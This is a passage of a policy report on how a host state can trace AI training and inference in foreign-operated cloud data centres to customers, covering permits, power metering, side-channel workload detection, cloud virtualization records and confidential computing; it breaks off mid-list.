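# Attributing AI workloads to customers in foreign-operated hyperscale clouds

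## How hyperscale clouds are shared and what attribution requires

Cloud computing means renting out computers over a network. The largest sellers, called hyperscalers, run very large data centres in many countries; Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best known. Many AI developers rent from them because few can afford to build their own data centres. A country can therefore have some of the world's most powerful AI hardware on its soil without owning any of it or knowing who uses it. That country is the host state. The operator is the company that runs the service and controls the hardware, and the home state is the country where the operator has its headquarters, most often the United States. Attribution means linking a piece of computing work (a workload) to the hardware it runs on and to the people behind it.

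The two main kinds of AI workload are training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which people or other programs use the trained model, for example to answer a question. Both run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Each calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size.

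The size of a training run matters to a host partly because some safety rules depend on it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator can't apply that threshold to a run it doesn't know about.

Export controls are another reason for a host state to know who rents its data centres. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that Chinese firms could use controlled American chips through the cloud even though they could not import them. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, cites a Bloomberg report that a US rule of 16 November 2026 requires data centres to have a licence to give customers in China, Russia, Iran and similar countries remote access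 to advanced American chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. A host state that doesn't know who the customers are can't tell which data centres could lose their main customer because of a US decision.

Security is another reason for attribution, since a foreign military might be among the tenants, or thieves might target a valuable model stored on a server. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) add that records of who used what let investigators trace responsibility after an incident. They also warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access an oversight scheme gave them, because frontier models are so valuable. A host state that asks for this information should expect operators to worry that it will misuse its access.

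### What the customer buys

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, is still the standard description of the business. The operator pools its machines and serves many customers from the pool, assigning and reassigning hardware as demand changes. Customers order computing resources without talking to anyone, and the operator meters what they use. A customer generally doesn't know exactly where its machines are, though it may be able to choose a country or a data centre.

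A customer opens an account and picks a region, the operator's term for a group of data centres in one area, such as London, Tokyo or Jakarta. It then decides how much of the software the operator will run. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking, and installs any software it chooses. Under a managed service, the operator runs more of the software, and in some cases the customer only types into a finished application. Attribution is harder under IaaS because the customer brings its own code and the operator has no ordinary business reason to read it.

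Customers can take capacity on demand, paying for machines as they use them, or reserve it. To reserve AI chips from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer picks the dates and the number of machines, and AWS makes them available on those dates. The service's manual, *Capacity Blocks for ML*, gives a limit of 64 instances (rented servers) per reservation and 256 at once across a customer's linked accounts. For one common type of server, 64 instances contain 512 GPUs, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024), so the overall limit is about 2,000 GPUs.

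That is small beside the tens of thousands of accelerators that Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use in 2024, but it isn't negligible. In 2024 a reservation could last 28 days; by June 2026 AWS (2026) was offering up to six months. Around 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for six months at 40% of their top speed, would perform roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. This estimate is generous, because training needs fast connections between chips and AWS promises to place machines close together only within a single reservation. But the limit applies to linked accounts. A customer with several unlinked accounts in different names would presumably have a separate limit for each, and anyone adding up its usage would first have to discover that the accounts belonged together.

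Customers who want more than this negotiate a contract. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes one that would give Tencent, the Chinese technology group, five years' access to roughly 100,000 accelerators in the Southeast Asian data centres of Oracle, an American operator. Tencent would pay about $2.1 billion of the price upfront. A deal like this can't be made anonymously with a credit card, so Oracle would know who its customer was, but the governments of the countries hosting the chips might not. Neither company has publicly confirmed the deal or said which chips it covers.

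### The parties, from the landlord to the owner

Up to six parties can stand between the building and whoever finally benefits from the computing:

1. The landlord owns the building and often supplies the power and cooling.
2. The operator runs the cloud service and controls the hardware.
3. A reseller buys capacity from the operator and sells it on.
4. The tenant holds the cloud account under which the work runs.
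5. The end user actually uses the computing power, and may be a customer of the tenant.
6. The beneficial owner is the person, firm or state that ultimately owns or controls a company in the chain, usually the tenant or the end user.

One organization can fill several of these roles. Amazon may own the building where it runs its cloud, and a university that rents a few GPUs for its own research is both tenant and end user.

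The host state normally deals with the landlord and the operator, because they need planning permission, a grid connection and a local company that pays tax. Everyone further down the chain can be abroad. A tenant needs no office or staff in the host state, and its ordinary business does not bring it to officials' attention.

The business of Datasection, a Tokyo-listed operator of AI data centres, involves most of these parties. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) describes its plan to run about 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Sydney building owned by the property trust DigiCo. Australian officials can easily find Datasection and DigiCo, but the customers are harder to identify. In the year to March 2026, nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue, 30.5 billion yen, came through one intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection won't name the end customer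 behind NauNau, citing confidentiality. The Financial Times and others have reported that Datasection's biggest customer is Tencent, which Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied.

Datasection describes this customer as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Such a company rents computing to others, so the "end customer" may not be the end user. Tencent may not be the end user in the Oracle deal either, since it could eventually offer spare capacity through its own cloud.

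### Five links and two facts

To attribute a workload, an official has to establish five things, each of which can be known while the next is not:

1. **Building:** which data centre the work runs in.
2. **Chips:** which accelerators in that building do the work, and during which hours.
3. **Account:** which cloud account ordered those chips for those hours.
4. **Legal entity:** which company or person holds the account.
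5. **Controlling party:** who owns or directs that entity.

The evidence for these links is held in different places. The host's permit files cover the building, but only the operator's internal systems connect chips to accounts. The contract or billing file identifies the legal entity. Its owners may be listed on a company register in a third country, or not on any register.

A complete chain identifies only who is responsible. The host also wants to know the type and size of the workload, which Heim and colleagues treat as the properties most relevant to governing frontier AI. They divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement (further training on a smaller set of data) and deployment, when inference happens. The same chips can do all of these in turn. Tencent's executives have said that new capacity will go first to training and then to inference, so a classification made in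 the first year of a contract may be wrong by the third.

Size is a matter of arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use

Operators already have most of this information, since they bill by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim note. The speed needs care because it depends on the numerical precision of the calculations. Datasection (2025) advertised a planned cluster of 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Osaka at over 100 exaFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second for each chip. That figure is for 4-bit precision, and at the 16-bit precision common in training, a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly a ninth as much.

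The formula gives the customer's total, which is only an upper limit on any single job. A customer that used 10^25 FLOP may have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or used it all to answer users' questions.

A data centre at Glomfjord in Norway is a good test of attribution because an unusual amount about it is public. Its operator is Nscale, a British AI cloud company that filed for a New York listing in September 2026. In *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, Dina (2026) went through the filings. They include a loan agreement that covers 2,304 B200 chips at Glomfjord and names the customer on the cloud contract, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. An official in Oslo could therefore have identified the building, the chips and the Singapore company renting them without asking anyone. But neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of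 TikTok. The Financial Times connected Spring to ByteDance, and reported that Spring had brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales.

If the official also reads the Financial Times, they have all the links that matter but still don't know what ByteDance does with the chips. 2,304 B200s running for 90 days at 40% of top speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to train a model over the European threshold, but the same total could equally come from three months of recommending videos.

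Glomfjord is also a lucky case. Nscale is much smaller than a hyperscaler, and outsiders can read its loan papers only because it was about to sell shares. Even then, its disclosure was incomplete. On 1 December, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) relayed a report of further deals that Nscale had not made public. A hyperscaler with many customers has no comparable reason to publish a contract with any one of them.

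### Shared, dedicated and in-house computing

Which link gives the most trouble depends on how the operator has divided up its hardware.

Most people picture a cloud in which many tenants share the same machines. Software splits each server into several virtual ones, keeps the tenants apart, and moves capacity between them as demand changes. The difficult step in attribution is then linking chips to an account, because that link may change from hour to hour and only the operator keeps a record of it.

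A tenant can instead take a whole cluster, a group of linked servers, for itself. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* reports a plan for an entire installation near Bangkok to serve a single customer based in the United States. The link from chips to account is then simple and stays the same throughout the contract. It is still hard to find out who the customer really is and what it is doing.

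The largest training runs usually fall under this second arrangement. Heim and colleagues assume that large-scale AI workloads run on dedicated, single-tenant infrastructure, since thousands of chips have to work in step, close together, for weeks. An official in the host country who cares only about frontier training can therefore ignore nearly all of a cloud's customers and concentrate on the few who rent entire clusters. But even a perfect method for telling apart customers on shared servers would do little to resolve these most important cases, because shell companies and resellers can hide the tenant of a dedicated cluster just as well as the tenant of a single virtual machine.

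Sometimes there is no tenant, because the operator is training its own models. Google does this, and so does Meta, which keeps most of its computing for itself. The responsible firm is then easy to identify, but the type and size of the work are harder to establish, because only the firm under scrutiny has the records. When a customer trains a model on rented chips, the operator can at least provide a second account, since it meters usage itself and has its own legal exposure. Heim and colleagues worry that an in-house developer could avoid a reporting duty by calling its usage internal or by not listing itself as a customer, and they argue that any scheme should explicitly cover such use. They compare the situation to a corporation that runs its own bank, and think regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

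## What a host state can see from outside the data centre

The official records for a large data centre include planning and grid applications, customs declarations for the servers and usually a permit for backup generators. Officials can also use satellite images and company announcements, and in principle they can measure the site's electricity use themselves. From this evidence they can learn a lot about the building and a fair amount about the chips. They can rarely identify the customer account, and when they can, it is usually because someone chose to publish the customer's name.

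### Planning files, grid connections and meters

Planning files identify the building and its owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large AI data centres, lists addresses, blueprints and the planned number of buildings among what its staff find in permit applications. Air-quality permits are especially helpful because they give the number of diesel backup generators and the power of each. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their total power can be used to estimate peak demand roughly, although the largest AI data centres increasingly install less backup than that. These documents need not identify a tenant that arrives two years later, even if it rents every chip in the building.

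The grid company has a firmer figure for power and knows who its customer is. In May 2025 the public utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was receiving 150 megawatts at its Colossus site and had asked for another 150, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The utility named the company behind the computing only because xAI ran the site itself. At a typical Amazon or Microsoft site, the electricity customer is the operator or its landlord, and cloud customers pay for power as part of their cloud bill.

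An official who knows the power can estimate the chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

number of chips = power for IT equipment ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

The overhead factor accounts for the rest of the servers and the network, and is about 1.74 for one of Nvidia's large B200 systems. With that overhead, 100 megawatts will run about 48,000 chips drawing 1.2 kilowatts each. If all of them worked on one training run at 40% of top speed, they would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under three days. The connection file would be the same if the chips were never used for training.

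The utility's meter records how much of its grid connection's capacity the site uses. This gives a rough upper limit on the computing done there. The readings are more useful when there are customer reports to compare them with, but a single meter can't show how much energy each tenant used. It also misses any power the site generates for itself. Aerial photographs of xAI's Memphis site from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while the company had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

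### Chip imports, satellite images and announcements

A host state can use its own customs records to estimate how much server hardware an operator has imported, because each import declaration identifies the importer and describes the goods. Officials may have to read the invoices to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The records may also not show where the servers end up, since a machine that enters the European Union through Rotterdam can go on to a data centre in another member state without a second customs declaration. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a commentary on estimating China's stock of chips, argues that the US government needs customer checks if it wants to know how China uses them.

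Satellite images can give a close estimate of a data centre's power capacity. AI data centres give off so much heat that most keep cooling equipment outdoors, and Epoch AI counts the units and fans to estimate the power inside. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. The method also works in countries where companies publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

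The errors can be large, though. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

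A host government can send an inspector to the site, so it needs these estimates less than a research group does, but images are still a cheap way to check companies' announcements. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined images from earlier that month and found that the foundations were unfinished. The steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Images reveal much less once a site is running, because a hall of busy chips looks the same from above whatever work they are doing.

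Announcements sometimes name a customer, and they are the only source here that regularly identifies more than the chips. Epoch AI combines them with all the other evidence it can find, and its database lists an owner of the chips for 86 of 96 sites and an AI lab using them for 71. It labels each name as confident, likely or speculative. These sites are mostly American, and most are very large, so journalists and investors have had good reason to investigate them. A host state with a mid-sized data centre that nobody writes about should expect to learn less. Even at well-studied sites, Epoch AI often can't find out what share of the chips each customer has, because the contracts are secret.

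### Reading one chip's electricity

None of these records shows what the chips are doing at a given moment, but electricity use might, because training and inference load the hardware differently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power supply spare, because so many chips peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

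Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to identify workloads on a single chip from the current it drew. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and recorded each combination ten times, for 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying data or sitting idle, bringing the total to 930.

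They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide first whether a recording showed AI work and then whether that work was training or inference. On language models left out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The main clue is the optimizer update, the part of each training step in which the chip changes the model's parameters, which does not happen in inference. The update depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the current drops and its pattern changes. Much cheaper equipment can also detect this difference, since accuracy was still around 95% with about 250 times fewer readings per second.

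An operator could try to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four such disguises in 680 further recordings, using a classifier trained only on the other three each time. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule aimed at the optimizer update. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

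These results are impressive for a probe that uses no information about the software. The probe also has an advantage over the chips' own power readings, which an operator could falsify. But the experiment used one chip and models small enough to train on it, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips. The inference test involved only reading text, not generating it, so it left out much of a chatbot's work. Someone also has to install the probe inside the server, and covering every chip in the 100-megawatt building above would take about 48,000 probes.

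The classifiers also may not carry over well to other setups. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One labelled every recording of ordinary prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run completely. Kimpson's measuring equipment differed somewhat from theirs, which may explain some of the errors, but an inspector moving from site to site would face the same problem.

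In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the chip's current as it does that work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. The monitor therefore doesn't need to be taught what training looks like. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 and a very small model of 168 million parameters. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared inference, typically in three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the data can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour during real inference.

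The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. Inspectors will notice if they forget to record a permitted workload, because the monitor will usually raise an alarm whenever that workload runs. But if the recordings include training, the monitor can miss hidden training, so inspectors need to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with workloads that should trigger an alarm.

An alarm also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Such a monitor might suit a site with a few known jobs, but a hyperscaler couldn't declare in advance all the code its IaaS customers run, because they can change it whenever they like.

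### Reading a whole facility's electricity

One meter at the site's edge would be far easier for a host state than a probe in every server. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether such a meter could be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. That rhythm drifts when equipment overheats or one slow chip delays the rest. The researchers therefore used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

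The technique detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of simulated power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulation assumed that the operator did not try to hide the training. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less; at one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Billing meters typically record energy over 15 minutes or more, so a host's existing records are useless for this purpose and it would have to install faster meters.

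A 1% false-alarm rate would also mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over many periods, with a target of one false alarm per thousand runs. They used this stricter test against the hardest attempts at concealment. Only one of the eight types of concealment they tried seriously impaired detection. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, an operator hiding this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

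The study took all its power data from a model because it had no measurements from a real site with many GPUs, and its description of inference is partly guesswork. Some harmless loads also have a rhythm similar to that of training. In a separate test, classifiers almost always mistook regularly timed inference requests and the cycling of a power controller for training. Batteries installed to smooth a site's demand on the grid could also remove the signal before it reaches the meter. The result is promising enough to justify a trial at a real data centre, but a host state should not yet base an accusation on it.

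### How much computing the energy stands for

Measuring the size of a workload is harder than recognising training. The basic relationship is simple:

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

However, energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranging from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on numerical precision. Even at 16-bit precision, energy per operation differed by a factor of two between the most and least energy-intensive work.

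They asked how much undeclared computing an operator could do before its energy use gave it away. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared work could plausibly explain, which leaves room for some hidden work:

most hidden operations = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With the measured values, the limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the period at the declared precision. It can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This worst case may be impossible to reach in practice, but work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity was hidden in a real test. The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and can assume that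 the hidden work is limited to certain kinds. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use.

A host state is in a weaker position than this imaginary inspector, because without a reporting rule it has no declaration to start from. Kimpson and colleagues also don't give a limit for a whole facility, since that would depend on how the operator spreads the work across its machines.

### Many customers behind one meter

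In the simulated data centre, one job takes 90% of the power used for AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. That split is realistic for a dedicated cluster but not for a hall with twenty tenants. A meter measures only the total load, which many different combinations of jobs could produce.

A very large run can still stand out because its chips' power draw rises and falls together. A hundred chips in step produce swings a hundred times as large as one chip's, while the swings of a hundred unrelated chips largely cancel out, leaving a total only about ten times as large. Several medium-sized runs are harder to tell apart because their rhythms are close together and can cross as they drift, and the detector follows only one path at a time. In one test, the alarm still went off every time when the main run's share of the power fell to a fifth. But the rest of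 the simulated load was also training and fine-tuning, which could have triggered the alarm instead.

Separate meters for each hall or row would help the host state attribute workloads to customers if each tenant kept to its own area, but the state would need the operator to tell it whether tenants do this.

Even a perfect signal would not identify the customer, because two companies that train the same model with the same software on the same chips draw the same current. With a good enough meter at Glomfjord, an official in Oslo could learn whether the chips were training a model, which is not in Nscale's loan papers, but could not learn that the customer was ByteDance. At a hyperscale site with no such papers, the official could learn from the same meter that somebody was training a large model, but would have to ask the operator who it was.

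## How virtualization and isolation hide which customer uses which chips

The operator can identify who is training the model because its software assigned the chips. Engineers divide a cloud into the data plane, which is the servers that do customers' work, and the control plane, which is the software that starts and stops rented servers and records who has them. Nearly everything an official can see or touch in a data centre belongs to the data plane, but the customer's account number is in the control plane, which the operator may run partly from another country.

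Cloud operators isolate customers so that none can read or disrupt another's work, and they keep hardware interchangeable so that they can rent it to someone else as soon as it is free. As a result, the hardware carries very little evidence of who is using it, although operators did not design clouds this way to hide customers from governments.

Amazon has published manuals for Nitro, the hardware and software behind AWS's rented servers, and Nvidia has published manuals for NICo, its open-source software for companies that rent out whole GPU servers. Other operators' systems will differ, but any operator that bills by the hour needs much the same records.

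### From the order to the chips

Suppose a company orders 64 servers, each with eight GPUs, for 30 days. Its order leaves an identifier at every step:

| Step | Identifier | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Account number | The customer and the operator |
| Server | ID of the rented server, which the operator's database matches to a physical machine | The operator, and the customer for its own servers |
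| Chips | Unique ID of each GPU | The operator, the customer using the GPU, and an inspector who can open the server |
| Ordinary network | Number of the customer's private network | The operator, and sometimes a person tapping a cable |
| Fast network between chips | Number of the group of chips that may communicate | The operator, and sometimes a person tapping a cable |
| Storage | ID of each disk or storage volume | The operator, and the customer for its own storage |
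| Release | Time at which the server became free | The operator and the customer |

Only the account number points to a customer. An outsider who reads any other identifier needs the operator's database to learn which customer it belongs to.

After a customer places an order, a scheduler picks the machines. A customer who orders eight GPUs rarely cares which ones they get, as long as they work. According to Nvidia's *Glossary*, a request to NICo can name a particular machine or let the software choose one from a pool, even at random.

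When a customer rents a virtual machine, a program called a hypervisor gives the machine a share of a physical server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the process. Each server contains a separate card, the Nitro Controller, which is the only route between that server and the control plane. The card receives the command to start a virtual machine and passes it to the hypervisor, which sets aside memory and processor capacity and attaches any GPUs. The system logs every command that the controller receives. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the control plane regularly collects these logs from the server.

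A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the customer's software runs directly on the main processors. The operator still controls the machine from outside. On AWS, the Nitro Controller can start, stop and reset the server through a separate management chip, and a security chip prevents the customer from altering the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. NICo normally relies on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Nvidia's *What is NICo?* explains that a program on the DPU checks for new network settings every 30 seconds. The operator therefore knows which customer has a bare-metal server, even though it runs none of the software on the main processors.

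A cloud operator can give a virtual machine access to a GPU in two main ways. Under passthrough, the hypervisor assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, and no other customer can use them until that virtual machine releases them. Two customers can still share one physical server. Nvidia's *Known Limitations* describes splitting an eight-GPU server into two virtual machines with four GPUs each. Alternatively, the operator can divide a single GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory, and rent them separately. This suits small inference jobs rather than frontier training.

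An inspector would learn even less from storage, because AWS's cards encrypt both the disks inside the server and the storage volumes it reaches over the network. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, which neither AWS's staff nor the customer's code can access, so an official who seized a disk could not read it.

### Separate networks on the same cables

The 64 servers have to exchange data with each other but not with another customer's servers in the next rack. All customers share the same cables, and software keeps their traffic apart. If each customer had separate cables, operators would have to rewire the hall whenever they reassigned a server to another customer.

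On Ethernet, the ordinary network, NICo does this with a standard called VXLAN:

1. A server sends a message to another of the customer's servers, as if the two were on a private network.
2. The DPU wraps the message in an outer packet. The packet carries the addresses of the sending and receiving cards and a number that identifies the private network.
3. The switches deliver the packet using only the outer addresses.
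4. The DPU at the other end removes the wrapping and hands over the original message.

The network number is 24 bits long, which allows about 16.8 million private networks on one set of cables. An older method, VLAN, allowed only 4,096. With either method, a wiring plan of the building doesn't show which servers belong to which customer, because servers can be reassigned to another customer without rewiring.

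Many AI clusters have a second, faster network called InfiniBand for traffic between servers. Nvidia's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes how NICo divides this network. The customer creates a partition and attaches its servers to it. NICo assigns the partition an unused number, called a partition key, from a pool set aside by the operator. The network's management software lets servers exchange data only if they have the same key. A key such as 0x1a3 doesn't identify the customer, and it can be reassigned to another customer once the partition is deleted. NICo's database lists the partition's owner, and an administrator can search it by the customer's organization ID.

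NVLink, the fastest of the three networks, connects the GPUs within a server or, in newer systems, a whole rack. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example in which an administrator splits a rack of 72 GPUs into two partitions of 36. The switch then lists the partitions as "part1" and "part2" and can display the positions and IDs of the GPUs in each. The list has no field for a customer. An administrator could name a partition after a customer, but nothing requires it.

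In NICo, customers can also set up NVLink partitions themselves through software, without knowing how the racks are laid out, according to Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning*. NICo compares the actual partitions with the requested ones every 60 seconds by default and corrects any differences. The operator's staff may never make a decision about a particular GPU, so on-site technicians may not be able to say who is using it, even if they want to help.

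### What an inspector in the hall would learn

An inspector in the hall could count racks, identify server models and note serial numbers. This would give a better chip count than satellite images or power estimates, and the inspector could compare it with import records. The operator would have to let the inspector in. AWS, for example, strictly controls entry at both the perimeter and the building, according to its *Nitro System security in context*.

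An inspector should not expect a cooperative technician to be able to plug a keyboard into a server and identify the customer or show what is running. Wilson (2026) states in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that no person or system can log in to the Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Wilson is an Amazon engineer, but the security firm NCC Group also reviewed the design in 2023 and confirmed Amazon's security claims. Amazon also has a computer-checked proof, 330,000 lines long, for a newer component that keeps virtual machines apart.

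Tapping a cable would reveal more, although how much depends on the cable. VXLAN doesn't encrypt anything by itself, so someone tapping an Ethernet cable at a NICo site could read the network number, the two cards' addresses and, unless the customer had encrypted it, the message. On AWS, recent network cards automatically encrypt traffic between customers' virtual machines if both servers have suitable cards. The switches still need readable delivery addresses, so the tapper would at least learn which machines were communicating, when, and how much data they exchanged.

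That is enough to guess which servers are working together. If 64 servers exchange enormous amounts of data with each other and hardly any with the rest of the hall, they are probably working on one job for one customer. A shared InfiniBand key would strengthen the guess. But Nvidia expects a customer to create roughly one partition per workload, so two groups of servers with different keys may belong to the same company. On servers that several customers share, a single network port can carry traffic for all of them, because the network card presents itself to each virtual machine as a separate device.

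Even unencrypted traffic between GPUs would be unlikely to contain the customer's name. During training, it consists mostly of numbers the chips exchange as they update the model. A specialist might learn something about the model from these numbers but could not trace them to an account.

The operator's management network carries the missing information, but tapping it would not help. AWS encrypts the commands to its Nitro Controllers and checks the identity of every sender, and NICo's main services also communicate over encrypted connections. Officials have to get the information from the operator.

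### Why a snapshot goes stale

Even if the operator gives the official an accurate list of which customer has each server, some entries will be out of date as soon as customers finish their work.

Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out what happens when a customer releases a bare-metal server under NICo:

1. NICo restarts the server with its own software in place of the customer's.
2. It moves the server from the customer's private network to an administrative one.
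3. It deletes the record of the rental and frees the network addresses.
4. It erases the disks, checks that the setting for overwriting memory is switched on, and removes the server from the customer's InfiniBand partitions.
5. It checks the hardware and marks the server "Ready", after which another customer can have it.

The cleaning that protects the previous customer's data also destroys the evidence an inspector would look for. Nvidia's *Network Isolation* says that NICo doesn't report a rental as deleted until every network confirms that the server has left all the customer's partitions. An inspector who arrives an hour later would find the server either blank or already assigned to another customer.

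With GPU passthrough, an operator can't move a running virtual machine to other GPUs, according to Nvidia's list of limitations. A customer therefore normally keeps the same GPUs until it stops the machine or something breaks. A list of which customer has which GPUs might stay mostly accurate for days or weeks, whereas a list of ordinary virtual machines in the same building could be out of date within minutes.

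Even so, occasional inspections could miss a large training run entirely. An inspector who visits on one random day each quarter has only about a 15% chance of finding a customer who rents chips for 14 days. In those 14 days, about 9,200 of Nvidia's B200 chips running at 40% of top speed would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A host state therefore needs a history, and each entry in it would look like this:

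account, physical server, GPUs, start time, end time

Anyone can add up an account's chip-hours from such entries. The company with 64 servers would have used 512 GPUs for 720 hours, or 368,640 GPU-hours, regardless of which physical machines it ran on. If one server failed halfway through and the operator replaced it, the history would have an extra entry but the total would be about the same.

A copy of the operator's live database may not be enough to build this history, because NICo deletes the rental record during cleanup. Administrators can still look up a machine's past states, such as "Assigned" and "Ready", but those states don't name the customer. To find out who had a server last March, they might have to combine old logs with billing records. Operators keep billing records for accounting and customer disputes, but these may list only the type of server and the hours, not the physical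 machine. A host that wants to identify the exact chips would need to know how long the operator keeps the logs that connect billing records to physical machines.

### The record exists, but the host can't read it

Attribution is still technically possible in a shared cloud. The operator has to decide which hardware to use before it can start a customer's server, and it has to know when the server started and stopped to send a correct bill. The difficulty for the host state is getting access to this information.

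Nvidia explains where each part of NICo runs. The site controller, with its database of machines and rentals, runs on a small group of servers inside the data centre it manages. The software that takes requests from administrators and customers can run in the same building or centrally in a cloud, and one central installation can serve many sites. A company could therefore manage a data centre in Jakarta from California, with the rental database in Jakarta and everyone authorised to read it in California.

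The information about a customer may also be split between countries. The database in the data centre might identify the customer only by an organization ID, while the name, contract and payment details are in a sales or billing system at headquarters. An official who obtained the local database might then learn, for example, that one organization had 512 GPUs for a month, but not which organization. To identify it, the official would also need the record from headquarters. Whether the host country could legally compel a foreign company to hand over either record is a separate question.

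This is why more technical surveillance of the data hall would reveal little for the money. A host could spend heavily on probes and taps to learn that certain servers form a group, while the operator's staff could find the same group and its account number by searching a database.

### Confidential computing hides the work but not the customer

Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and cables. The data is normally unencrypted while a processor works on it, and a sufficiently privileged administrator might be able to read it. Confidential computing closes this gap with features built into the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works on Nvidia's two recent generations of GPU, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds details of the checks:

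1. The operator creates a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts, and assigns it one or more whole GPUs.
2. Software in the virtual machine and firmware in the GPU agree on a secret key. They use it to encrypt the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU.
3. The GPU signs a report on its hardware and firmware with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A checking service compares this report, and a similar one from the main processor, with values known to be good. This step is called attestation.
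4. If the check succeeds, the customer sends the secrets needed to do the work, such as the key that decrypts its model.
5. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the encryption keys.

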